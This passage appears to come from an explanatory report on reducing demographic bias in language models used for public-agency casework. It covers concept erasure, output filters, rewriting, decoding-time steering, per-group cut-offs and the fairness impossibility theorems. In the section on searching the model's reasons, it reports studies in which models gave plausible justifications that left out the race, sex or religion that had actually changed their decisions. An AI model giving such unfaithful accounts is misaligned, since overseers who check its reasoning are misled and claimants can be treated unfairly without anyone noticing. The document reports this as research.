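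Karvonen and Marks knew of this failure, which is partly why they derived their directions from one kind of text and tested them on another. Their better result may have come from using larger models, from editing every layer instead of one, or from removing a single direction per characteristic instead of 500 dimensions. No experiment has separated these explanations. A caseworker's form can easily change from paragraphs to bullet points, so an agency would have to retest the edited model whenever its template changed.

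### What linear removal guarantees

Long before today's chatbots, researchers were removing directions from word embeddings, which represent each word as one fixed list of numbers. A popular correction for gender bias removed the "she"-to-"he" direction from the embeddings of words that should be gender-neutral. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that this mostly hid the bias instead of removing it. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words and used a standard program to sort them into two clusters by similarity. After the correction, the clusters still matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before.

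The correction had moved "nurse" away from explicitly female words, but "nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 of the corrected words predicted the original gender association of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a person's group from a model's activations better than a constant guess if, and only if, the groups' average activations are identical. A linear classifier multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. The paper also gives a formula for the smallest edit that makes these averages identical.

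Affine concept editing doesn't generally meet this condition. In the two-number example, the edit moves the group averages from (14, 7) and (2, 1) to (10.4, 2.2) and (5.6, 5.8). The averages now have the same position along u but still differ, so a classifier that looked only at the first number could often tell the groups apart. They differ because dividing by σ tilts u away from the line between the original averages. Without the division, both averages would have moved to (8, 4). Karvonen and Marks kept it because it reduced the damage to the Gemma 3 models' general knowledge. Their low bias figures therefore come from testing the models' decisions, without a mathematical guarantee.

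Even a perfect linear edit leaves nonlinear information about group membership in place. Suppose everyone in one group has the value 8, while half of the other group has 4 and half has 12. Both averages are 8, so no linear classifier can separate the groups, but a rule that checks whether the value is exactly 8 separates them perfectly. Language models can compute such rules because they are nonlinear.

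He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much information survives erasure, using models that process images instead of text. They applied the LEACE formula to photographs of faces and tried to recover the erased trait. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to calculate the edit and about 0.55 on new ones. A small neural network scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on the new images.

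Further training can also undo some of the benefit. In one LEACE experiment, the language model BERT converted short biographies into numbers, and a classifier used those numbers to guess each person's occupation. Erasing gender from the numbers cut the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their occupation from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited numbers raised the gap to 0.158.

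He and colleagues also prove that complete linear erasure forces an unavoidable trade-off between usefulness and fairness when base rates differ. In the earlier benefits example, 10% of applications in group A and 20% in group B contain an error. Suppose a fair and useful risk score averages 70 for applications with an error and 20 for those without, in both groups. The overall average is then 25 for group A (0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 20) and 30 for group B (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20). Linear erasure forces the overall averages of any linear score to be equal. The score must therefore either stop distinguishing applications with errors from those without, or give people with the same outcome different average scores depending on their group.

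Erasing information can make a model much less accurate. He and colleagues tried to erase signs of a chest tube from X-ray data used to detect collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat with such a tube. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, a linear detector's score fell from 0.907 to 0.731. A neural network's score fell only from 0.918 to 0.897 because it could still use information that the edit had hidden from linear methods. A language model is more like the neural network, so erasure may reduce its accuracy less but also hide less information from it.

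### When the decision depends on the group

Some decisions require information about the person's group. A state pension depends on age, a disability benefit on disability, and maternity pay on pregnancy. If software deletes Shabana Akhtar's date of birth, the model can't apply an age limit, and if it deletes every sign of disability from her claim for a disability benefit, the model can't assess whether she qualifies.

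In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that most fairness tests ignore cases where groups should be treated differently. A model that treated every group the same could get a perfect score on 32 of the 37 tests they reviewed. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which require distinguishing between groups. One concerns a clothing shop that bans headwear. Under US law, the shop can refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap but may have to accommodate a hijab. Other questions ask which of two religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum from a particular country.

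They used two measures. Difference awareness is the share of questions requiring a distinction on which the model picks the correct group. Contextual awareness is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct. Suppose a model picks the correct group on 600 of 1,000 questions that require a distinction and treats the groups alike on the other 400. It also draws a distinction on 200 of 1,000 questions where it shouldn't. Its difference awareness is 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that always treated groups alike would have a difference awareness of zero.

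GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on either of these measures. Anti-bias instructions reduced difference awareness in nearly every case and sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. For example, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then deny it. The asylum questions were an exception. Wang and colleagues suspect that the instructions made models less likely to deny asylum to both groups. Instructions that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to draw distinctions where they shouldn't.

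These results come from 2024 models and questions based partly on US law, and they concern instructions, not redaction or edited activations. But redaction is less selective than an instruction, because a model can't use a fact that isn't in the file, even when the fact is relevant. An agency can reduce this problem by removing information only from the steps that don't need it. For instance, ordinary software could check Akhtar's age against the rules while the model summarised a version of her file without her date of birth.

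Activation editing is harder to confine in this way. Karvonen and Marks's edit acts on every word in the prompt, so in an asylum interview it would change how the model processes both the claimant's name and her account of violence against women. They measured the edit's effect on yes-or-no hiring decisions and general knowledge, but did not test whether a summary of such an interview would still convey why the claimant's sex mattered to her claim.

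## Filtering and rewriting what the model writes

An agency can also correct the model's output without changing the case file or the model. It can screen the text and block anything offensive, have another model rewrite it, or steer the model's choice of words as it writes. Screening and rewriting need only the finished text, so they work with closed models.

### How an output filter works

An output filter is a second program, a classifier, that scores a text for each kind of harm, such as hate speech or threats. The agency chooses a threshold, and its software acts on any text that scores above it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways of acting on the score. The software can block the text automatically, pass the score to a human reviewer who decides, or call in the reviewer only when the score is close to the threshold. Jigsaw, the Google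 subsidiary that makes a widely used filter called Perspective, advises against full automation because such classifiers make mistakes.

Many recent filters are language models, known as guard models or guardrails. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 to label text as safe or unsafe under fourteen risk categories. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) applied another guard model, ShieldGemma, to both sides of a conversation and treated the conversation as blocked once either side scored 0.5 or more, but some biased replies still got through.

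Filters are best at catching slurs and open hostility. Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services in 2024. One set of texts contained explicit hate in online comments. Another contained implicit hate, which expresses prejudice without slurs, for example by claiming that people with darker skin are worth less. All five services had trouble with implicit hate. These are the results for four of them:

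| Service | Explicit hate missed | Harmless text flagged (explicit set) | Implicit hate missed | Harmless text flagged (implicit set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 7.5% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| Google | 1.8% | 58.4% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 20.4% | 63.9% | 16.4% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 75.4% | 1.2% |

Google's service missed the least, but only because it flagged so much, including more than half of the harmless comments in the explicit set. The services may have improved since 2024, and the implicit examples may not resemble what people write, because a language model wrote many of them. Still, a filter that reliably blocks a slur in a draft letter, and perhaps a crude stereotype, could easily pass a politely worded stereotype.

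### Unequal decisions in acceptable letters

A filter has a more basic limit that better classifiers wouldn't remove. Suppose an agency runs a counterfactual test on 1,000 matched pairs of benefit applications, with a name typical of group A on one version and of group B on the other. The model decides each application and drafts the letter. It refuses 300 of the group A applications (30%) and 240 of the group B applications (24%).

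All 540 refusal letters are polite. Each thanks the applicant, cites a rule about income and explains how to appeal. The filter gives every letter a score near zero and passes them all. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the letters to the two groups read the same, and any threshold that blocked group A's refusals would block group B's too. Even if the filter blocked a letter, the agency's software would only produce a differently worded refusal.

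The unequal treatment appears only when someone compares the decisions within each pair:

| | Group B version refused | Group B version approved |
|---|---|---|
| Group A version refused | 220 | 80 |
| Group A version approved | 20 | 680 |

In 900 pairs, the two versions got the same decision. In the other 100, either the name changed the outcome or the model answered inconsistently. Inconsistency alone should hurt both groups about equally, giving roughly 50 pairs in each direction, but group A lost in 80 and group B in 20. McNemar's test, which *Biases in the Blind Spot* used to detect bias in hiring, lending and admissions, measures how unlikely such a split would be by chance. A common form of the test gives (80 − 20)² / (80 + 20) = 36, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

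An agency can't make this comparison with live cases alone. Those cases would show only the two refusal rates, which can differ because the claimants' circumstances differ.

### Searching the model's reasons

Since the letters don't reveal the bias, an agency might have an official or another program search the model's step-by-step reasoning for mentions of race or sex.

In their résumé tests, Karvonen and Marks checked the written reasons that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o gave in settings where the models had made biased decisions. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or sex. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the candidate's apparent race or sex had flipped the decision for 63 résumés, and the model's reasoning didn't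 acknowledge either characteristic in any of these cases.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that the type of task affects whether a model's written steps reflect how it reached its answer. The steps are likely to do so for a hard mathematical problem, because the model may need them to solve it. It doesn't need them to screen a résumé, and it can easily produce a plausible justification for either decision.

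In a lending example from *Biases in the Blind Spot*, adding one sentence about an applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, although the finances were identical. When the model refused the loan, it said the applicant's debts were too large for their income, but when it approved the loan, it said good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

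Some models disclose more than others. On one race-related factor, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race in 67.5% of its initial responses, and GPT-4.1 did in 6%. But in loan cases, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, and a reader can't tell from this whether the background affected the decision. A search for group names would also miss a model that cited a proxy, such as an activity common in one group. Reading the reasons can expose some bias, but finding none is very weak evidence that the decisions are fair.

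### False alarms

Filters can also create unequal treatment. The best-known early evidence is a 2019 study of hate-speech datasets by Maarten Sap and colleagues, which Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) recount in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. Sap's team found that classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem came from the people who labelled the training data. Labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

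Much newer models show a similar pattern. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 messages in both standard American English and African American English, with the same meaning, and asked 19 general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, about them. Eighteen models rated the African American English versions as more toxic, and all 19 rated them as angrier. The average difference in toxicity ratings across all 19 models was 9 percentage points. An agency that used a general-purpose model as its filter could reproduce this bias.

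*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the filters in image generators on five English dialects, including Indian and Jamaican English, and compared the effect of dialect with that of typing errors. It concluded that the filters penalised dialect specifically, and didn't just handle unusual text badly.

An output filter mostly reads the model's own standard English, so dialect matters most when a summary quotes the claimant, or when the agency also screens incoming messages. Text about minorities is harder to avoid. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guard models on sentences from the web and measured how often each one flagged mentions of different groups:

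| Guard model | Transgender people | Cisgender people | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

Cisgender people are those who are not transgender. The overall rates are high because every sentence had already triggered at least one older filter. The sentences also differed in more than the group they mentioned, so some of the gap may reflect what people write about each group. But two student annotators reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged. They were deciding what to remove from a model's training data, which is a different question from what an agency may send to a claimant.

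In casework, the subject matter alone could set off such a filter. A summary of a transgender woman's asylum claim has to say that she is transgender and may have to describe sexual violence. If the filter blocks the summary, her case waits for a reviewer while others proceed. If the software instead has the model write a milder version, the summary may lose the facts her claim depends on. Privacy rules could cause more false alarms, because case files are full of personal information. On sentences that the older filters had passed, a third of Llama Guard 3's alarms were about privacy.

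Filters are also weak in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the larger version of the guard model it introduces wrongly flagged 60.7% of harmless texts in Indic languages and 52.6% in Southeast Asian ones. Sabadin and colleagues tested five filters in eleven languages on hateful and harmless sentences with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of filter and language, the filter told the two apart less accurately than a native speaker did. More capable filters did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew.

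An agency that counted only false alarms could misread such results. A filter that detects almost nothing in a language will rarely flag harmless text in it, so it may appear to treat that language's speakers especially well while passing most of the abuse aimed at them. Raising the threshold to protect a group from false alarms also lets through more of the abuse directed at that group.

### Rewriting the text

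An agency can have a model rewrite a text instead of blocking it. Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, tested this on climate change messages that language models had written for particular audiences. In 660 pairs, one message addressed men and the other women, while the topic, position and region stayed the same. Another 330 sets contained one message for each of four age groups, which gives six pairs per set and 1,980 age comparisons in total.

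Islam used Qwen2.5-7B to propose the rewrites, DeepSeek-V3.1 to help select them, and Gemma 4 31B to rate the final pairs without being told which messages had changed. The separate final rater matters because the selection rule accepted a rewrite only if DeepSeek's rating of the difference between the messages fell. DeepSeek's ratings were therefore bound to improve, even if no other reader would notice a change.

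The target of the rewriting was a formula that scores how forceful a message sounds:

P = A + C + 0.1 × I

A measures words that express agency, C measures certainty, and I measures commands. The targeted gap is the absolute difference between the two messages' scores. Separately, the models rated how much the messages in a pair differed in assertiveness, certainty, directness and warmth, each from 0 to 3, and Islam averaged the four ratings.

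Simple rule-based edits to the words in the formula cut the average targeted gap between messages for men and women from 0.727 to 0.309. But the average difference in tone rose from 1.047 to 1.162, as rated by DeepSeek, which had no part in choosing the edits. Ratings by Gemma and a fourth model, Olmo, also showed an increase, though only about half as large. The same happened with the age comparisons and with two other methods that targeted the formula. An agency that tracked only the targeted gap would have reported a reduction of more than half and missed that the messages had become less alike in tone.

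Letting DeepSeek select the rewrites on tone worked better, but the independent ratings improved by only about 0.01 to 0.03 on the 0-to-3 scale, averaged over all pairs, most of which stayed unchanged. Rewriting also risked changing the content. Under the policy that edited the most pairs of men's and women's messages, automatic checks flagged a possible change of meaning in 24% of all pairs. One accepted rewrite changed both the age group the message addressed and a recommendation it made. In an asylum summary, a similar change could alter the claimant's account.

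The experiment used climate messages, not decisions, so it can't show how rewriting would affect refusal rates. In the benefits example, rewriting would change the wording of a refusal but not the decision. The method also needs a matching text for comparison. An agency has only one letter for each claimant, so it would have to generate a second as though the claimant belonged to another group.

### Steering the words during writing

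Decoding-time methods influence which word the model picks next. If the model expresses its decision in a word such as "approve" or "refuse", these methods can affect the decision as well as its wording.

One approach is re-ranking, in which the model proposes several words or passages and a second model, the judge, picks the best. Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, scored each candidate word from 0 to 1 for fairness and for fluency, then combined the scores:

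score = α × fairness + (1 − α) × fluency

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much fairness counts. Suppose the model is completing "The surgeon said ___ would be late". The judge gives "he" 0.4 for fairness and 0.9 for fluency, and gives "they" 0.9 for fairness and 0.8 for fluency. With α at 0.5, "he" scores 0.65 and "they" scores 0.85, so the software picks "they".

Raheem also tried two other versions. In the first, the judge explains what is wrong with a word and the model revises it. In the second, the model checks its own word against eight fairness principles. The first version worked best, raising the average fairness score by as much as 0.40, a large gain on a scale from 0 to 1. But the test used 200 sentences with one missing word, half in English and half in Urdu. The judge that guided the revisions also scored the results, so the gain partly reflects the circularity that Islam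 avoided. The models were also old and small. Three were open models with 3 to 4 billion weights, the fourth was GPT-4o-mini, and all date from 2024 or early 2025.

Checking every word takes a lot of computation, so Raheem added a quick test of whether a word could carry a stereotype. Only 13% of words needed the full procedure with GPT-4o-mini, but 95% did with Gemma 3 4B, so the test saved no computation there.

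A model used to judge and re-rank another model's answers can also be biased. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested reward models, which are trained to score answers and can serve as such judges. Every one preferred stereotyped continuations to anti-stereotyped ones on gender, but preferred anti-stereotyped ones on religion. Opposite biases like these could cancel to near zero in an average over all topics, so an agency choosing a judge would need separate results for each characteristic.

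Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, avoid a judge by running the same model on two versions of the prompt. One is the original, and in the other, neutral markers replace words that reveal the person's group. At each step, the software blends the raw scores, or logits, that the two versions give to every possible next word:

blended score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × masked score

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, and at λ = 1 the blended score comes entirely from the masked version. Suppose the model is choosing between "approve" and "refuse", and gives "approve" a 40% chance when it reads Shabana Akhtar's full file but 50% when her name and pronouns are masked. Blending the scores equally (λ = 0.5) gives about 45%. The method then discards words that are too improbable in either the blended or the masked version. Its statistical guarantee applies to this choice of candidate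 words at each step, on average over similar texts. The method doesn't guarantee that a whole summary is fair or that two groups get equal approval rates.

COFT reduced standard measures of bias by 30% to 55% across six models, with a median of 38%, and left accuracy on reasoning tasks about the same. If a 38% reduction carried over to the 6-point gap in refusals, about 3.7 points would remain, but no experiment has tested COFT on benefit decisions. The method needs the model's scores for every candidate word, which suppliers of closed models often don't provide. It can only weaken the effect of words that the software masks, so any proxy left in Akhtar's file, such as the mention of a maternity ward, could still influence the decision.

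## Adjusting scores and cut-offs

When a model's output leads to a yes-or-no decision, an agency can change the rule that turns the output into a decision without changing the model or its text. Engineers call this post-processing. It needs a score for each case, such as the probability that a claim contains an error, and a cut-off above which the agency acts. A summary of an asylum interview has no score, so post-processing can't correct it.

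### From an answer to a score

An agency can turn a language model's next-word probabilities into a score by asking a multiple-choice question. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, gave models facts about people from a US census survey and asked whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The score compares the probabilities of the two answers:

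score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The researchers asked the question with the answers in both orders and averaged the scores to cancel out the effect of position. They also tried asking the model to state a probability between 0 and 1.

Scores are calibrated if they match actual outcomes, so that, for example, 30% of people who score 0.3 turn out to earn more than $50,000. Most of the models ranked people well by likely income, but their scores were badly calibrated. GPT-4o mini's multiple-choice scores were off by 24 percentage points on average, while its stated probabilities were off by only 5. Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, tended to give multiple-choice scores near 0 or 1 even when the facts left the answer quite uncertain. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) still found large differences in calibration among seven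 open models, with scores from 0.18 to 0.78.

Poor calibration makes a cut-off misleading. Suppose an agency approves every claim with an error score below 0.05. If the scores are calibrated, at most 5% of those approvals will contain an error. Without calibration, the share could be much higher, as *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) shows. The agency can reduce this problem by refitting the scores to past cases with known outcomes.

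Calibration can also differ between groups. In the income test, Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores 0.17 lower, on average, than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. The gap was 0.13 for Yi 34B. Cruz and colleagues found no gaps this large in the other models, and in some the bias was in the opposite direction. When the same score means different things for different groups, officials have an incentive to treat the groups differently, according to *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), and separate cut-offs are an explicit way to do so.

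### A separate cut-off for each group

The standard method comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. To achieve equal opportunity, an agency takes four steps:

1. Collect past cases with each person's score, group and true outcome.
2. For every possible cut-off, calculate how many people in each group would get the good outcome, separately for those who merit it and those who don't.
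3. Pick a target, such as giving the good outcome to 90% of those who merit it. Find the cut-off that achieves this in each group, and add up the cost of the resulting mistakes.
4. Repeat step 3 for other targets, choose the cheapest, and apply each group's cut-off to new cases.

A benefits agency, for example, might investigate people in one group who score above 0.6 and people in another who score above 0.7, so that it investigates 10% of the innocent people in each group.

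Equalised odds is a stricter condition, which requires groups to receive the good outcome at equal rates both among people who merit it and among those who don't. Often one fixed cut-off per group can't achieve this, so the method gives a group two cut-offs and decides the cases between them at random. This lowers the accuracy of decisions for the groups that the score predicts well to the level of the group it predicts worst.

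Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of each rule using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender that profits from a group of borrowers only if at least 82% of them repay, and compared each rule with the most profitable set of cut-offs:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
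| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

With a single cut-off, among people who would have repaid, Black people were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian people. Equal opportunity removed this gap but reduced profit by about 7%. Hardt and colleagues think it is an advantage that the lender bears this cost, because the lender can reduce it by predicting better. A public agency has no profit to lose, so the harm would instead come from missed errors and needless investigations, and claimants would bear some of it.

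Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification*, prove that, under several common fairness measures including statistical parity and equal opportunity, the most accurate fair rule sets a cut-off for each group. But the proof assumes that the agency knows the true probabilities. The agency has to estimate them from past cases, and small groups may have too few. If 40 past claimants of one nationality made no error and the true false positive rate is 10%, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 17.5%. The agency also has to know each new claimant's group and use it in the decision, which the law may not allow.

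### Changing borderline decisions

Reject option classification changes only the decisions the model is least sure about. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, assume that bias slightly raises some people's scores and slightly lowers others', so it would change the outcome only for people near the cut-off.

The agency chooses a threshold θ between 0.5 and 1. For each person, the model gives a probability p that the favourable decision is right. If either p or 1 − p is above θ, the model's decision stands. Otherwise the case is borderline, and the software approves the person if they belong to the disadvantaged group and refuses them if they don't.

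With θ at 0.6, the borderline cases are those scoring between 0.4 and 0.6. The agency approves a disadvantaged applicant who scores 0.45 but refuses an applicant from the other group who scores 0.55. This is the same as using a cut-off of 0.4 for disadvantaged applicants and 0.6 for everyone else. The agency would also use the 0.4 cut-off if it considered wrongly refusing a disadvantaged applicant 1.5 times as bad as wrongly approving one, since θ/(1 − θ) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A larger θ changes more decisions, and the agency can use past cases to find the value that gives the reduction in disparity it wants.

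In their Dutch experiments, Huijzer and Chen found bias concentrated in borderline cases, which supports the assumption behind this method. But the method needs scores that show which cases are borderline. If a chatbot gives most people a score near 0 or 1, few will fall between 0.4 and 0.6, and the correction will miss any biased decision that the model made with high confidence.

The basic rule applies whether or not a particular borderline applicant suffered any bias. Kamiran and colleagues also propose a more careful version, which compares each borderline person with the most similar people in the other group and copies the decision most of them received. The online textbook chapter *Post-processing Algorithms* mentions another option, which is to send uncertain cases to a human expert. This may suit a public agency better than automatically favouring one group, though the expert may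 be biased too.

All these rules except referral to an expert require the agency to know each person's group. *CAFP* (2026) avoids this by running the model on each case twice, once for each value of the protected characteristic, and averaging the two scores. An agency could score Shabana Akhtar's claim once as a woman's and once as a man's. The average would be the same whether the claimant was a woman or a man, but proxies left in her file could still affect both scores.

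### A closed model as a source of features

*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) presents a method for closed models that doesn't require knowing a new applicant's group. The language model answers a few questions about each person, and a much smaller program, trained with a fairness rule, makes the decision from those answers.

In the version for predicting income, the software first prompts the model to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 and records the probability of each answer. It then prompts the model to predict the person's race, once assuming a high income and once assuming a low one. Multiplying these probabilities gives one number for each combination of two income levels and five racial categories, making ten numbers, compared with 810 in the original table of data. The researchers adjust these numbers to match people whose income and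 race they know, then train the small program on them.

They tested the method with GPT-4o and three open models on five datasets. The last column shows how far from statistical parity the most accurate classifier was, among those built on the language models:

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Training examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 2,000 | 17.7 points |
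| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Race | 10,000 | 30.5 points |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Race | 2,000 | 22.0 points |
| BiasBios | Occupation, from a biography | Sex | 20,000 | 9.0 points |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Religion mentioned | 20,000 | Not tested |

For CivilComments, they compared false positive rates instead.

Reducing such a gap usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and the agency can choose how far to go. Any method should do better than choosing at random between a classifier with a gap and one that avoids a gap by giving everyone the same answer. For example, if the first is 80% accurate with a 20-point gap and the second is 70% accurate, tossing a coin for each applicant to decide which to use would give 75% accuracy and a 10-point gap. A useful correction might reach 78% accuracy with the same gap.

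Xian and colleagues' method generally did better than this kind of mixture on all five datasets. On Adult, with fewer than 1,000 training examples, it also beat training a fair classifier on the original data or on the model's internal numbers. With more examples, it stopped improving and the alternatives overtook it. The method may therefore suit an agency with few past cases. But the main comparisons combine accuracy and fairness into one score, so they don't show how much accuracy an agency would lose by closing a particular gap.

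The method also requires the model to predict people's race or sex, which claimants might reasonably object to. Leaving out this prediction made the results worse in most tests but made little difference on COMPAS, where the model's answers identified race correctly only 66% of the time (chance would be 50%). The method needs the probabilities of the model's answers. If the supplier hides them, the agency can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

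### Why the measures conflict

When base rates differ, making one measure equal usually makes another unequal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why with an equation that holds within any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In the benefits example, p is the base rate of errors. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those errors that the model flags. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, so 1 − PPV is the false discovery rate. FPR is the false positive rate.

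The equation comes from counting. In a group of N people, pN have an error, and the model flags TPR × pN of them. If a share PPV of all flags is correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for each correct one, or TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV in total. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people without an error gives the false positive rate.

Take the same base rates as before, 10% in group A and 20% in group B, with 1,000 applicants in each. This time, the model catches 60% of errors in both groups, and half of its flags are correct in both:

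| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with an error | 100 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 60 | 120 |
| All flags | 120 | 240 |
| False flags | 60 | 120 |
| Applicants without an error | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15% |

A blameless person in group B is more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in group A, even though the model catches the same share of errors in both groups and its flags are equally likely to be correct.

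The agency could equalise the false positive rates by raising group A's to 15%. Group A would then have 135 false flags and 60 correct ones, so only 31% of its flags would be correct, compared with 50% in group B. The agency would wrongly investigate 75 more people without helping anyone in group B. Alternatively, it could lower group B's rate to 6.7% and keep half of the flags correct, but the equation shows that the model would then catch only 27% of group B's errors.

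This conflict was behind a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely American defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to be rated high-risk. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from one Florida county and found that both claims were right. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so equally reliable ratings had to produce unequal error rates.

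*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, people with the predicted outcome have the same average score in both groups, and people without it also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. This applies to any way of assigning scores, including an official's judgement.

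### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem implies that every gap between groups is unavoidable. In many of the résumé tests, changing the name on a file changed the decision, and unequal base rates don't make that inevitable.

The theorems also allow for approximate fairness. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let the false positive rate, the share of errors missed and the share of flags that are correct each differ by up to 5 percentage points between groups. Many combinations of rates met all three conditions when base rates differed by less than 20 points. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that approximate fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but how close to equal or perfect depends on the allowed difference between groups.

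The conditions are harder to meet when the outcome is rare. In Bell and colleagues' tests on real data, employment predictions could meet them across racial groups with base rates between 42% and 50%. But no solution existed for one Ukrainian school exam, with base rates of 4% for female students and 11% for male students, at any of the selection sizes they tried. Errors in benefit claims may be similarly rare. The program also used the true outcomes to search for solutions, so finding one doesn't show that an agency could build a model to match it.

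A 5-point tolerance can also allow a large relative gap. If the model in the benefits example caught only 30% of errors, with half of its flags still correct, the false positive rates would be 3.3% in group A and 7.5% in group B. The gap of about 4 points would be within the tolerance, but blameless people in group B would be more than twice as likely to face an investigation as those in group A.

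Better prediction reduces the number of people wrongly flagged. If the model still caught 60% of errors but 80% of its flags were correct, the false positive rates would fall to 1.7% and 3.75%. The ratio between the groups would be the same, but 30 blameless people in group B would face an investigation instead of 120.

When measures still conflict, an agency can justify putting one first, a choice Amsterdam had to make in its welfare pilot. If a flag leads to a stressful investigation rather than help, the false positive rate matters a great deal because it measures the harm to people who did nothing wrong. When a high-risk rating brings a penalty, Chouldechova suggests that it may be best to equalise the error rates and accept that flags will be less reliable in one group. However, officials might then learn to take that group's flags less seriously.

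### Equal rates and correct decisions

Even a well-chosen measure describes groups, but each claimant needs the right decision in their own case. Changing a group's cut-off doesn't change the order of the scores within it. If the agency raised group B's cut-off until the false positive rate fell from 15% to 10%, it would spare 40 of the 120 blameless people. Those 40 would have the lowest scores, but they wouldn't necessarily be the people on whose files the model made the worst errors. If the model made errors in processing Shabana Akhtar's telephone interview and gave her a very high score, she would still face an investigation.

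Random cut-offs can give different decisions to two people in the same group with identical files. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) examines this tension between group and individual fairness in methods that adjust cut-offs.

Equal or unequal rates also don't show why a score differs between groups. Hardt and colleagues demonstrate this with two imaginary lending systems. One changes people's scores according to their group, while the other uses only their wealth, which differs between groups. Both systems produce the same statistics for scores, groups and repayment, so no test based on those statistics can distinguish them. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend using such measures to find possible problems, not to prove that a system is fair.

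All these rates also depend on knowing the true outcomes. Chouldechova points out that the COMPAS data record only the reoffending that the authorities detected, and that American police solve fewer than half of violent crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the measured error rates will be wrong.

The same could happen in a benefits agency. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in each group really made an error, but investigators looked less hard at group A and found only half of its errors. The model treats both groups identically, and the errors it flags in group A are as likely to be missing from the records as any others:

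| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 200 | 200 |
| Errors in the agency's records | 100 | 200 |
| People flagged who made an error | 120 | 120 |
| People flagged who made no error | 80 | 80 |
| True false positive rate | 10% | 10% |
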